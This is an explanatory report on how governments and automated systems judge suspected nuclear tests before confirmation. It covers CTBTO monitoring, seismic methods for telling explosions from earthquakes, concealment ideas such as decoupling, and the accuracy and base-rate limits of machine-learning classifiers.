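# Acting on AI verdicts before they are confirmed: lessons from nuclear test monitoring

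## What is the problem with a verdict that arrives before its check?

Nuclear test monitoring means detecting nuclear explosions and telling them apart from earthquakes, mine blasts and other disturbances. Governments have done it since the 1950s, mostly to learn whether other governments were keeping a promise not to test, and the first answer has usually come well before the proof. On 12 February 2013, an automated network run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) registered a magnitude 4.9 tremor near North Korea's test site, and governments had the first data in little more than an hour. The first physical sign that the source was nuclear came 55 days after the tremor, when two radioactive forms of xenon gas reached a detector in Japan (CTBTO, 2013).

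Governments responded before the xenon was detected. North Korea announced the test the same morning, and within three days members of the UN Security Council had held urgent consultations and called it a grave violation of three earlier resolutions, according to CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013). The announcement made it easy to respond so soon, and without it governments would have had little besides records of ground motion to go on for nearly eight weeks. An AI system that names the cause of an event within minutes can leave people in that harder position, with an answer that is probably right but that nobody has yet been able to check.

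### The terms of the decision

| Term | Meaning | Example from test monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | A stated judgment, by a person or a machine, of what caused an event or who was responsible | "This tremor was an explosion" |
| Confirmation | A check of the verdict that uses evidence or methods the verdict did not depend on | Finding radioactive xenon after a verdict based on ground motion |
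| Attribution | Assigning an event to a cause or to a responsible party | Tying an explosion to a particular state |
| Overseer | The person or body entitled to act on a verdict and answerable for the result | A government that belongs to a test ban treaty |
| False alarm | A verdict that a violation occurred when none did | Calling an earthquake a test |
| Miss | A violation that observers judge harmless or fail to notice | Calling a small test a mine blast |
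| Base rate | The share of all events of a given kind that really are violations | Nuclear tests as a share of all recorded tremors |

Confirmation is the strictest of these terms. An analyst who reviews a machine's work applies a different method to the same signals. That will catch many of the machine's errors, but not a fault in the signals or a mistaken belief that the analyst and the programmers share. Xenon is a stronger check because it reaches the detector through the air and detecting it does not depend on seismology.

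The base rate is the term people most often leave out. CTBTO analysts reviewed and released 760,000 events between June 1999 and May 2023, according to *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO* by Qorbani, Wang and colleagues. North Korea's six declared tests all fall in that period, and the network detected every one, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*. That is about one declared test in 127,000 events. Suppose a classifier run on all these events was right 99 per cent of the time, both on tests and on everything else. It would very probably catch all six tests, but it would also raise some 7,600 false alarms, or about six a week for 24 years.

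Nobody would use a classifier so crudely. Many tremors are too deep, or in too unlikely a place, to be tests, and the base rate of tests is far higher among shallow tremors beside a known test site. An overseer can therefore learn very little from "99 per cent accurate" without also knowing which events the figure covers and how many of them were violations.

### Finding, attributing and acting

People who argue about a suspicious event often treat three questions as one: what happened, who is responsible, and what should be done. For an underground test, the second is usually easy to answer, because a hole drilled in a state's own test site leaves little doubt about who drilled it. It would be harder to answer for an explosion in the open ocean, and for most cases in which an AI system identifies who is responsible as well as the cause.

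The third question caused trouble from the start. In 1958 the US government asked a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe whether anyone could monitor a test ban. The panel had data from only one contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton RAINIER test in Nevada, and it included no diplomats or political scientists. It nonetheless judged that the political advantages of a ban were large and the risks small. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, see this as an early case of a problem that persisted in later debates, in which governments asked technical experts to settle fundamentally political questions. Seismologists can determine how small an explosion a network can identify, but whether that is small enough to justify signing a treaty is a political question.

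That summer, American, British and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed on a design for a worldwide detection network, but not on what should follow a detection. The Western side wanted an on-site inspection of every suspicious event that the network could not identify. The Soviet side wanted a commission to decide case by case whether to inspect, with a veto for each member.

Fred Iklé, an American strategist, took up this gap in a RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960). He argued that the risk of detection is unlikely to deter a violator who does not also fear consequences large enough to outweigh the gain. A year later he asked, "After detection—what?" Roberts (2001) returned to the question after four decades of treaties, in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, and found many more tools for responding to violations,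 but also a new difficulty. Allies had come to distrust American evidence, partly with good reason, but some also found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to agree to penalties, so an apparent dispute about facts may really be about who will bear the burden of acting on them.

An accurate verdict directly helps establish what happened and, in part, who did it. It cannot settle what to do, because that also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would cause and whether the response would work. A verdict with a 90% chance of being right is ample reason to ask the suspected state for an explanation, but weak support for an irreversible response. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for requests for explanation once it is in force, and gives the state 48 hours to reply.

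Even if seismic data proved that a state had carried out a nuclear test, people could still disagree about how to respond. In 2026 the United States alleged that China had set off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, and President Trump threatened to resume American testing. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, argues that new American tests would be a disaster even if the allegation were true, because other states would follow. Someone who starts from Iklé will answer that a violation without consequences encourages further violations.

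### The treaties and the network

Three treaties frame the record.

- The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.
- The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, between the United States and the Soviet Union, limits underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, meaning the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions everywhere. It is not in force.

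The CTBT takes effect only when all 44 states listed in its annex have ratified it. By October 2026, 188 states had signed it, and Tonga had become the 179th to ratify, as Matangi Tonga's *Tonga ratifies Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, completing Treaty across Pacific region* (2026) reported in July. Nine of the 44, including the United States, had still not ratified it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but its monitoring arrangements already operate provisionally. The International Monitoring System (IMS) is a worldwide sensor network designed to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 293 certified stations. Some stations record shaking in the ground, some listen for sound in the oceans or for very low sound in the air, and some sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The first three kinds work fast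 and can locate an event, but they cannot reliably show that an explosion was nuclear, so the network relies on the radioactivity measurements for that.

The data go to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna. Its computers work out which signals at different stations came from the same event and send member states automatic event lists one, four and six hours afterwards. Analysts then correct the lists and issue a reviewed bulletin. Each state, rather than the centre, has the right to make "the final judgement" on a suspicious event, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. In the terms set out above, the IDC helps with the finding, and the governments are the overseers, who may each reach their own conclusion from the same data.

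### Why checks lag

A check can be slow. Xenon has to seep up through rock and then drift with the wind to a station, which may take days or weeks, and sampling and measurement take at least two more days. Extra staff or computing power would not make the xenon arrive sooner.

Other checks need access to the site of the tremor. Inspectors there could look for evidence on the ground, and CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime* describes such an inspection as the final verification measure. But states can request one only after the treaty enters into force, and until then the party with the most to hide controls access to the site.

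Cost is probably a more common obstacle. The automatic lists come out around the clock at little extra expense, whereas the reviewed bulletin needs trained people. Qorbani and colleagues, who work at the centre, estimate that at least 20 per cent of the analysts' workload is beyond the unit's capacity, so it often brings in two outside helpers. During provisional operation the centre aims to issue the bulletin within 10 days, while the treaty will require it within two, although in 2013 analysts working around the clock issued it by the next day. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in research, where an author structures an argument once but every reader who wants to check it has to reconstruct it.

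Sometimes no check is possible. After North Korea's 2009 test, the network never found radioactive gas. The Arms Control Association calls the available seismic data on the Lop Nur allegation inconclusive, and no inspector can visit the site.

An overseer usually cannot tell at the outset whether a check will come late or not at all. On 12 March 2013, four weeks after the North Korean tremor, the CTBTO had still found no gas that it could tie to the event. A government counting on xenon could not know that day whether it would wait another month or, as in 2009, never get an answer.

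### What faster machines change

For any single event, a quicker verdict hardly lengthens the wait for confirmation. A system that answered in one minute instead of one hour would have added 59 minutes to a wait of 55 days. The earlier answer also gives overseers more time to act on it before it is checked. But volume has a larger effect. When verdicts are easy to produce, machines produce more of them, and each one waits for the same checkers.

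*Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economic analysis of work with AI, puts this into a short formula. When people cannot keep up with the load,

checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)

Here G is the number of outputs that need checking, V is the human capacity to check them, κ (kappa) is how much of that capacity each output uses, and m is the portion of the checking that machines can scale up as needed. If m is 0.2 and people can do half of the checking left to them, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. If the number of outputs then doubles and nothing else changes, the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.4. If machines could do all the checking (m = 1), the share would stay at 1 however many outputs arrived. The formula doesn't measure how many of the unchecked outputs are wrong.

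Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the gap to keep growing across the whole economy, because computing power drives down the cost of automating a task while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. Their model is theoretical, but something similar has happened on a small scale at the IDC, where more stations and better software have greatly increased the number of events while the number of analysts has risen only slightly.

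Machines can also reduce the analysts' work. In 2025 a working group of the CTBTO's member states approved NET-VISA, a machine-learning program that assembles signals from many stations into events, as the new starting point for the analysts' review. It is meant to give them a better draft to start from. That would lower κ in the formula, and if κ halves while G doubles, the checked share stays the same. Getting this stage right matters a good deal because the automatic lists are the first of the centre's products that would show a suspicious explosion, as *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2023) points out.

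Using a second AI system to do the check is riskier. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because the two systems may share blind spots. Under this report's definition of confirmation, a second model confirms very little if it analyzes the same data in much the same way.

### Why the test ban record is useful

Few fields have had as much practice as nuclear test monitoring at judging events before they were confirmed. In the three decades after the early negotiations failed, six countries set off more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests, about one a week, and other governments tried to identify each one from a distance. Earthquakes created heavy background noise from the start. Richards and Zavales estimate that about ten a day produced waves comparable in size to RAINIER's.

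The record also contains mistakes that had consequences. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected RAINIER no more than 250 miles away, then raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres when scientists protested. Even the second figure was doubtful, because the Alaskan record behind it showed numerous signals of similar size on the same day. In 1963 a general belief that seismic monitoring could not verify an underground ban did much to keep underground tests out of the treaty. By the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, monitoring had reached the standard that the United States had wanted in 1963. Nobody can know whether a better forecast would have produced a full ban, but the pessimistic verdict was based on very little data and its consequences for governments lasted decades.

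Much of the argument is also in print, so later readers can see what each side knew at the time and how well the judgment held up. Scientists argued publicly about which discriminants (measurable features of a signal that differ between explosions and earthquakes) to trust, and about cases such as the 1997 Kara Sea event, in which the United States acted on a first verdict.

The comparison with AI verdicts is imperfect in one respect. Seismic waves obey physics that both sides of a dispute accept, and the IDC gives every member state the same data. An overseer who has a model's answer but not the evidence behind it is in a weaker position than any government was in 2013.

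## How are underground explosions told from earthquakes?

An underground explosion and an earthquake both send waves through the Earth. A seismometer records only how the ground moves beneath it, so analysts must infer the cause from that motion. P waves arrive first, squeezing and stretching the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does in air. S waves travel more slowly and shake the rock sideways. Surface waves spread along the ground. Explosions and earthquakes produce these waves in different proportions, and several of the best methods for telling the two apart measure those proportions.

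### Four steps and their errors

Monitoring has four steps, in this order: detection, association, location and identification (*Uncertainty in the Predictive Capability of Detectors that Process Waveforms from Explosions*, 2019). Each step uses the results of the one before, so a mistake in an early step can cause errors in all the later ones.

Detection means picking out a signal from the background noise at a station. The ground is never quite still, so a sensitive detector picks up many meaningless signals. Making it less sensitive reduces these but causes it to miss small events.

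Association means deciding which signals at different stations came from the same event. In the case of RAINIER, nobody could firmly tie the doubtful signal recorded in Alaska to the test. The work has grown since then. The IDC's reviewed bulletin contained 23,082 events in 2002 and 34,849 in 2024, according to *Influence of Event Definition Criteria (EDC) on IDC SHI products* (2025). A longer internal list held 47,553 events in 2024, about a quarter of which were left out of the official bulletin because they did not meet its criteria.

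Locating an event means finding its latitude, longitude, depth and time. Solving for these four unknowns takes P-wave arrival times from at least four stations, plus a model of how fast the waves travel through the rock between the event and the stations. If the speeds in the model are wrong, the calculated location will be wrong too. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device called GNOME in salt in New Mexico, at a depth of about 350 metres. Seismologists calculated a depth of about 130 kilometres, where only an earthquake could have happened. A Soviet proposal of 1960 would have let inspectors search only 200 square kilometres around the estimated position, and Richards and Zavales point out that the true site lay outside that area.

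Identification, the last step, needs a clearer signal than detection does. Seismologists use P waves to measure an event's size as body-wave magnitude, or mb, and each whole unit means ground motion ten times larger. *Identifying Seismic Events*, a survey from the late 1980s, gives a rough rule that a network can reliably identify only events at least about half a unit larger than the smallest it can reliably detect. The network can detect events between those two levels but can't reliably tell whether they were explosions or earthquakes.

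### What each source does to the rock

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward about equally in every direction, which makes P waves. A perfectly symmetrical explosion would make no S waves.

In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. Each block squeezes the rock ahead of it and stretches the rock behind it. The P waves therefore leave in four lobes, two that begin with a push and two that begin with a pull. Because the movement is a sideways slip, most of the energy goes into S waves, and the P waves are only about a fifth as strong. A fault also breaks over a much larger area than the wall of an explosion cavity, so earthquakes usually produce longer, lower-frequency waves.

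In theory, underground explosions should produce hardly any of the waves that shake the ground horizontally, but in the early 1960s seismologists found that some explosions produced strong ones. After that, according to *Identifying Seismic Events*, they had little confidence in a discriminant based purely on theory until it had passed stringent tests on real explosions and earthquakes.

### Location and depth

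The easiest way to rule out an explosion is to find that nobody could have put a bomb there. If an event lies under the ocean and underwater microphones recorded no explosion, it was an earthquake. The same is true of an event confidently located below 15 kilometres, since the deepest nuclear tests were about 2.5 kilometres down and hardly anyone has drilled below 10.

Seismologists can measure the depth of a source from an echo. Some of the energy travels up from the source, bounces off the surface and reaches the station after the first P wave. The longer the delay, the deeper the source. Near China's Lop Nor test site, all the earthquakes from 2000 to 2008 with well-determined depths were at least 5 kilometres down, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical review for the US government.

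These two checks do most of the sorting. Richards and Zavales cite a finding that they could clear 90 per cent of events of mb 4.5 and above. But a shallow event on land remains open to suspicion, and the number of such events rises steeply as magnitude falls. *Identifying Seismic Events* gives these approximate yearly counts:

| Earthquakes of at least this mb | Worldwide | On Soviet land |
|---|---|---|
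| 5.0 | 950 | 23 |
| 4.5 | 2,700 | 67 |
| 4.0 | 7,500 | 183 |
| 3.5 | 21,000 | 500 |
| 3.0 | 59,000 | 1,400 |
| 2.5 | 170,000 | 4,000 |

A treaty that bans tests down to mb 3 rather than mb 4 therefore gives the monitors nearly eight times as many earthquakes to rule out, with weaker signals from each.

### First motion

An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so its first P wave should lift the ground at every station. An earthquake's first P wave should lift the ground at some stations and drop it at others. One clear downward movement is therefore good evidence of an earthquake. Upward movement at every station is much weaker evidence of an explosion, because an earthquake also pushes outward in some directions, and all the stations may happen to lie in those directions.

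Whether first motion can distinguish an earthquake from an explosion depends heavily on where the stations are. Distant stations typically record upward first motion from earthquakes at Lop Nor, just as they would from a bomb. The Urumqi station, about 250 kilometres away, recorded clear downward motion for 7 of the 20 events that one study examined. The other 13 needed another method. Noise also limits the method, because many P waves grow gradually out of the background and nobody can tell which way the ground moved first.

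### Body waves against surface waves

A more dependable method compares mb with surface-wave magnitude, or Ms, which seismologists measure from waves with a period of about 20 seconds. Explosions produce these long waves only weakly. In 1963 James Brune and colleagues compared 35 explosions with more than 100 earthquakes whose shorter waves were similar in size. Most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion.

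The gap can be much wider. LONGSHOT, an American nuclear test in the Aleutian Islands in 1965, had an Ms of only 3.9. An earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1, with surface waves more than 100 times as large.

The IDC uses the comparison to remove natural events from its lists automatically. The line in its original rule was

Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.20

Events above the line have the strong surface waves of an earthquake, and those below it remain possible explosions. LONGSHOT falls below the line and the matching earthquake above it. (The line runs between 3.9 and 6.1 for any mb from 4.9 to 6.6.)

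North Korea's 2009 test was much closer to the line, with an mb of 4.5 and an Ms of 3.6. At that mb the line is at an Ms of about 3.4, so the test fell slightly on the earthquake side. The IDC did not screen it out, because an event has to clear the line by a margin that allows for measurement error. Seismologists later proposed a different line, Ms = mb − 0.64, which gives 3.86 at mb 4.5 and puts the test on the explosion side.

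Nobody has fully explained why the North Korean tests had such strong surface waves. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2021) studied the problem after reports that the rule had failed to identify some of the tests. The National Research Council suggests that the cause may be the depth of burial or other conditions, which North Korea has not disclosed. Whatever the cause, a rule fitted to one set of test sites nearly classified a real nuclear test at another site as an earthquake.

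"Not screened out" is also a weak verdict. The centre compares each event with its criteria for natural and other non-nuclear sources, as *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB* (Villagran-Herrera, 2025) describes. An event that stays on the screened list may still be an ordinary earthquake whose signals were too faint to show it. This often happens with small events, because their surface waves disappear into the noise.

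### P against S at high frequency

For smaller events, seismologists rely more on regional waves, recorded within about 1,600 kilometres of the source, because these keep the high frequencies that distant signals lose. They measure the amplitudes of the P and S waves at perhaps 6 to 8 cycles a second, correct for the route the waves took, and divide the P amplitude by the S amplitude. An explosion should give a high ratio.

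The first North Korean test, in 2006, was a good trial of the method because it released less than a kiloton in a region with no earlier nuclear tests. Its mb and Ms separated it from earthquakes less well than those of earlier tests elsewhere, but its P-to-S ratio stood out clearly. In one comparison at Lop Nor, six nuclear explosions had consistently higher ratios than most of the 27 earthquakes, though a few earthquakes came close to the explosions at some frequencies.

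The IDC has been more cautious with this evidence than the research might suggest. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* reports that the centre's prototype in the 1990s compared regional P and S waves to help screen events. But Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, who work at the centre, report that using its regional score, the "rscore", raised the risk of screening out an explosion. The centre still calculates and stores the score. Its caution makes sense for an automatic filter, where the worst mistake is to hide a test from everyone who reads the filtered list.

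Hard cases usually need several methods. On 13 March 2003, a magnitude 4.3 event occurred near Lop Nor, and analysts studying distant signals were unsure what it was. *Hypothesis Tests on Rayleigh Wave Radiation Pattern Shapes* (2021) found that surface waves with a pattern like this event's are particularly hard to distinguish from an explosion's, even with 12 sensors. Special studies resolved the question using five kinds of evidence: the P-to-S ratio, a downward first motion at Urumqi, the depth echoes, a model of the whole long-period signal, and some of the mb and Ms measurements. These depend on different parts of the signal and are unlikely to fail for the same reason, though all five rely on seismic records.

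None of these methods reliably distinguishes a nuclear explosion from a chemical one, because both push outward from a small source. Large mining blasts are somewhat easier to tell from nuclear explosions because mining companies fire them as a hundred or more small charges with short delays between them, which spreads out the source. This also makes them look rather like small earthquakes.

### How seismologists learned this, 1958 to 1963

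The experts who met at Geneva in 1958 accepted only first motion as a way to tell explosions from earthquakes. That choice shaped the negotiation, because first motion is useful only where the signal is clear, so better identification required more stations. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which its designer expected to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more.

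The Western experts also would not rely on stations run by the country they were monitoring. They pointed out that someone at a station could switch a few wires and turn a push into a pull on the record, making a bomb look like an earthquake.

Two months after the conference, the United States carried out the HARDTACK II tests in Nevada. Only two of the eight underground explosions gave seismic data good enough to judge the planned network. American seismologists concluded that they had overestimated RAINIER's magnitude, and that first motion had to be three times as large as the noise, rather than twice, to be readable. A lower magnitude for the same explosion meant more earthquakes of matching size. In January 1959 the American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that there might be 10 to 15 times as many such earthquakes as previously thought, and that the planned network would reach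 its 90 per cent standard only at about 20 kilotons.

Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number in those two countries was about zero.

The Soviet delegation first objected to the new data on the grounds that the seismometers were not the model the Geneva experts had specified, which was a poor argument. Its reasonable objections were that fewer than 30 of the stations had been calibrated well enough to measure magnitude, and that the Americans had averaged in readings from a "shadow zone", roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from a source. The Earth's structure weakens the waves at that distance, so those readings made the explosions look smaller than they were. The technical group could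 not agree, and the three delegations attached separate statements to its report.

From then on the negotiators argued mostly about inspections. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, with about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government accepted the threshold, but it also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and refused a fixed number of inspections. It later offered three a year. By the winter of 1962–63 Kennedy wanted 8 to 10 and Khrushchev would accept 2 to 3, and they did not agree on a number. The July 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

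The evidence was already improving. The HARDTACK dispute had led the US government to spend far more on seismology, including a standard network that grew to about 125 stations worldwide. In 1962 new data lowered the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Brune's comparison of surface waves was published on 1 June 1963, less than eight weeks before the signing and too late to affect the negotiations. By the late 1960s seismologists could routinely apply the mb and Ms method down to mb 4.5, somewhat below the threshold the two governments had discussed in 1960.

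The pessimists of 1959 were right that first motion was a poor way to tell explosions from earthquakes, but they mistook the limits of that one method for the limits of seismology. More first-motion readings could not have corrected that mistake, and the breakthrough came from measuring a different wave.

### Muffling an explosion

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the network. In early 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation proposed a way to deceive it, now called decoupling. In an ordinary underground test the bomb sits close to the rock, and the explosion crushes and permanently deforms the rock and sends out a strong wave. If the bomb hangs in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and the wave is much weaker.

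Latter calculated that this could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300. A government panel estimated that the factor would be closer to ten in practice, and tests with chemical explosives in 1960 supported the principle but gave a factor below 300. The National Research Council uses a factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock. A factor of 40 lowers the magnitude by about 1.6 units. The council judged that seismologists could detect events near Lop Nor down to magnitude 2.8. With that threshold, a factor of 40 would raise the largest explosion likely to go undetected there from about 20 tons to about 900 tons.

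Underground tests can be hard to identify as well as to detect. *Identifying Seismic Events* estimates that a decoupled test of 1 to 10 kilotons could look like a chemical blast of 10 to 100 tons or an earthquake of magnitude 2 to 3. A network might well record such a test but fail to distinguish it from thousands of mine blasts and small earthquakes.

Decoupling is hard to carry out, however. In 1962 an American project planned to build a cavity for a 100-ton explosion, expecting the work to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not begun to build the cavity. A country that wanted to cheat would also have to dispose of the excavated rock in secret and keep radioactive gas from leaking out.

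The United States is still trying to measure the effect. On 30 September 2026, its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve detection of decoupled tests. NNSA (2026) announced the experiment the same day but did not give the size of the charge or any results.

It was probably the second of three explosions described in *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Myers, Abbott and colleagues, 2024). The team planned to fire three identical charges of 13,580 kilograms in the same tunnel complex and change only the space around them. For the first explosion, in October 2023, it packed the charge in sand so that the force passed directly into the rock. It planned to fire the second charge in 2026, in a half-dome with a radius of 11 metres, and the third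 in 2027, in a smaller chamber that would only partly muffle the blast. Because the charges are identical, any difference between the signals should come mainly from the chambers.

The 2023 explosion registered magnitude 1.7, according to *Seismic DAS observations of a large underground chemical explosion in dry tuff* (2025). If the large chamber muffled the second explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, its magnitude would be about 0.1 to 0.4. The tunnel is in soft volcanic tuff, so the result may not apply directly to granite or salt.

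NNSA describes decoupling as the method China used in the alleged test of June 2020. China called that allegation "entirely unfounded" (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, Reuters). The Nevada experiment can show analysts how a muffled test would look on a seismogram, which would help them judge the 2020 records but would not establish what happened at Lop Nor.

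### Hiding behind an earthquake

A state could also try to hide a nuclear test by setting off the bomb while an earthquake is shaking the same seismometers. In 2012 the National Research Council concluded that this would not work. In *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes* (2025), Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz tested that conclusion at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory.

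Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025) describes how researchers made their own recordings containing both an explosion and an earthquake, because real ones are rare. They took records of real explosions in Nevada from NVAR, a local array of seismometers, and scaled them down to imitate smaller explosions. They added these signals to real ground-motion data from two separate months in 2019, sometimes during earthquakes and sometimes when there was only background noise. They then searched for the signals with a correlation detector, which checks incoming data for close matches to a stored signal.

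In background noise, the detector found 97 per cent of the signals that imitated a shallow 1.7-ton explosion, but only 37 per cent when they overlapped with signals from an earthquake. The earthquake was within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometres of the explosion, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025). Earthquakes also masked one another, and the detection rate for repeating events such as those in a swarm fell from 92 to 16 per cent.

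The drop is large, and the test was in one way easy for the detector, which was looking for scaled copies of a signal it already had. It would have no such template for a state's first test at a new site. On the other hand, 1.7 tons is only a thousandth of RAINIER's yield. Los Alamos says that an earthquake can hide an explosion only if the explosion is so small that a single array could detect it, and if no radioactive gas or other traceable material escapes. Decoupling would raise that size limit. If it reduced the signal by a factor of 40, an explosion of nearly 70 tons could produce a signal as small as the one in the study.

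The timing would also be difficult. Nobody can predict exactly when an earthquake will happen, so a state would have to keep a device ready underground and fire it within a minute or two of a suitable earthquake. Its best chance would be during an earthquake swarm or a series of aftershocks, when another is likely soon.

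## How accurate are machine classifiers at telling them apart?

Recent machine classifiers correctly distinguish explosions from earthquakes about 90 to 97 per cent of the time on recordings that resemble their training data. Their accuracy usually falls in a new region or at a new distance. Most studies evaluate them on quarry blasts because recordings of nuclear tests are scarce. Because these tests are so rare, even a very accurate classifier would produce far more false alarms than detections of real tests.

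### How a classifier learns

Researchers start with seismograms already labeled, for example, as "earthquake" or "explosion". A program predicts the label of each one, compares its prediction with the given label, and slightly adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error. After many rounds, the researchers test it on recordings they had set aside.

Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, compared two ways of classifying seismic recordings from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The four labels were earthquake, explosion, noise, and "surface event", which mostly means a rockfall or avalanche.

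One way to build a classifier is for people to choose what it measures. Kharita and colleagues reduced each seismogram to 65 features, such as its dominant frequency and how quickly the shaking reached its peak. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, then labelled 88.5 per cent of the test recordings correctly. Three of the features were the hour, the weekday and the month, which help because quarries operate during working hours. These features could mislead someone looking for a secret nuclear test, since a government can choose when to carry it out.

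The other way is to give a neural network the recording itself and let it learn the useful patterns. Two networks that use the raw waveform scored 84 and 92 per cent. Two that use a spectrogram, a chart of each frequency's strength over time, scored 92 and 94 per cent. One of these can process a day of data from a station in nine seconds.

The networks give each recording a probability for every label, and the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. To classify a whole event, Kharita and colleagues averaged the probabilities across stations and chose the label with the highest average. This method can therefore label an event an "explosion" whether the average probability is 95 per cent or 40 per cent.

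The labels used to train and test classifiers are also verdicts, usually made by analysts. Linville, Pankow and Draelos (2019), in *Deep learning models augment analyst decisions for event discrimination*, trained networks that agreed with analysts in Utah more than 98 per cent of the time. In 70 per cent of the disagreements, the network was right and the label was wrong. About 1 per cent of the catalogue was mislabelled, so a classifier that scores very close to 100 per cent on such data may be reproducing some of the analysts' mistakes.

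### Adding physics to the network

A network can also receive physical measurements alongside the raw recording. In *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a model with two branches. One reads waveforms or spectrograms, and the other takes the P-to-S amplitude ratio and the difference between two magnitude measures, one of them based on how long the shaking lasts. The combined model did better in new regions than a network without these measurements. One would expect this because the difference between an explosion's push and an earthquake's slip is the same everywhere, while the finer details of a waveform depend on the local rock.

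Srivastava, Faber and Srivastava (2026), in *An Interpretable Physics Informed Multi-Stream Deep Learning Architecture*, built a similar comparison into their network. At each moment it calculates

vertical-to-horizontal ratio = Z² / (N² + E²)

where Z is the vertical motion and N and E are the two horizontal motions. A high ratio suggests the P waves of a nearby blast, and a low one suggests the S waves of an earthquake.

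Srivastava and colleagues trained a model on 3,000 recordings each of earthquakes, blasts and noise, and it labelled 97.56 per cent of 900 test recordings correctly. It got all 300 noise recordings right, so its accuracy on the 600 earthquakes and blasts alone was about 96 per cent. The researchers had left out the noisiest recordings, and their training and test data came from the same Pacific Northwest collection, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform elsewhere.

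### Results on nuclear tests

In 2024 Mark Hoggard of the Australian National University and colleagues published a statistical method that does not need a neural network. It uses the moment tensor, a mathematical description of how the rock deformed at the source, to calculate whether the event looks more like an explosion or an earthquake. According to the Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy?*, the method raised the success rate on 140 known American explosions from 82 to 99 per cent, which cut the number missed from about 25 to one or two.

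It also identified all six North Korean tests. Several older methods had failed to identify the 2017 test as nuclear, even though its yield, somewhere between 100 and 370 kilotons, produced a strong signal.

The 99 per cent is the share of explosions the method caught. Anyone using it would also need to know how many of the 1,149 earthquakes in the same dataset it mistook for explosions. American testing also took place largely in the Nevada desert, an unusually well-recorded site.

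Researchers have more recently tested neural networks on nuclear explosions at many sites. In *Limits of explosion discrimination for monitoring efforts with machine learning*, Barama and Kong (2025) describe a two-branch model developed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. The model labels the first waves to arrive at each station as an earthquake, an underground nuclear explosion or noise.

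Barama and Kong, in *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, give the size of the datasets:

| Recordings | Earthquake | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 25,170 | 25,170 |
| Test | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Held out | 1,000 | 1,044 |

Barama and Kong enlarged the nuclear dataset by making copies of each recording with the P wave arriving at different times, so the number of distinct nuclear recordings is probably much smaller than the table suggests. Many tests also took place at the same few locations and in similar conditions. A network could score well by recognizing a familiar site, so Barama and Kong separated the training and test data by location.

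The model's accuracy was around 90 per cent. Adding features such as the direction of first motion and the rate at which the P-wave shaking dies away made it slightly more robust. It performed slightly worse on recordings made 5 to 20 degrees (roughly 550 to 2,200 kilometres) from the source, where the signals vary more than they do farther away. This matters because small tests may be recorded clearly only at such distances.

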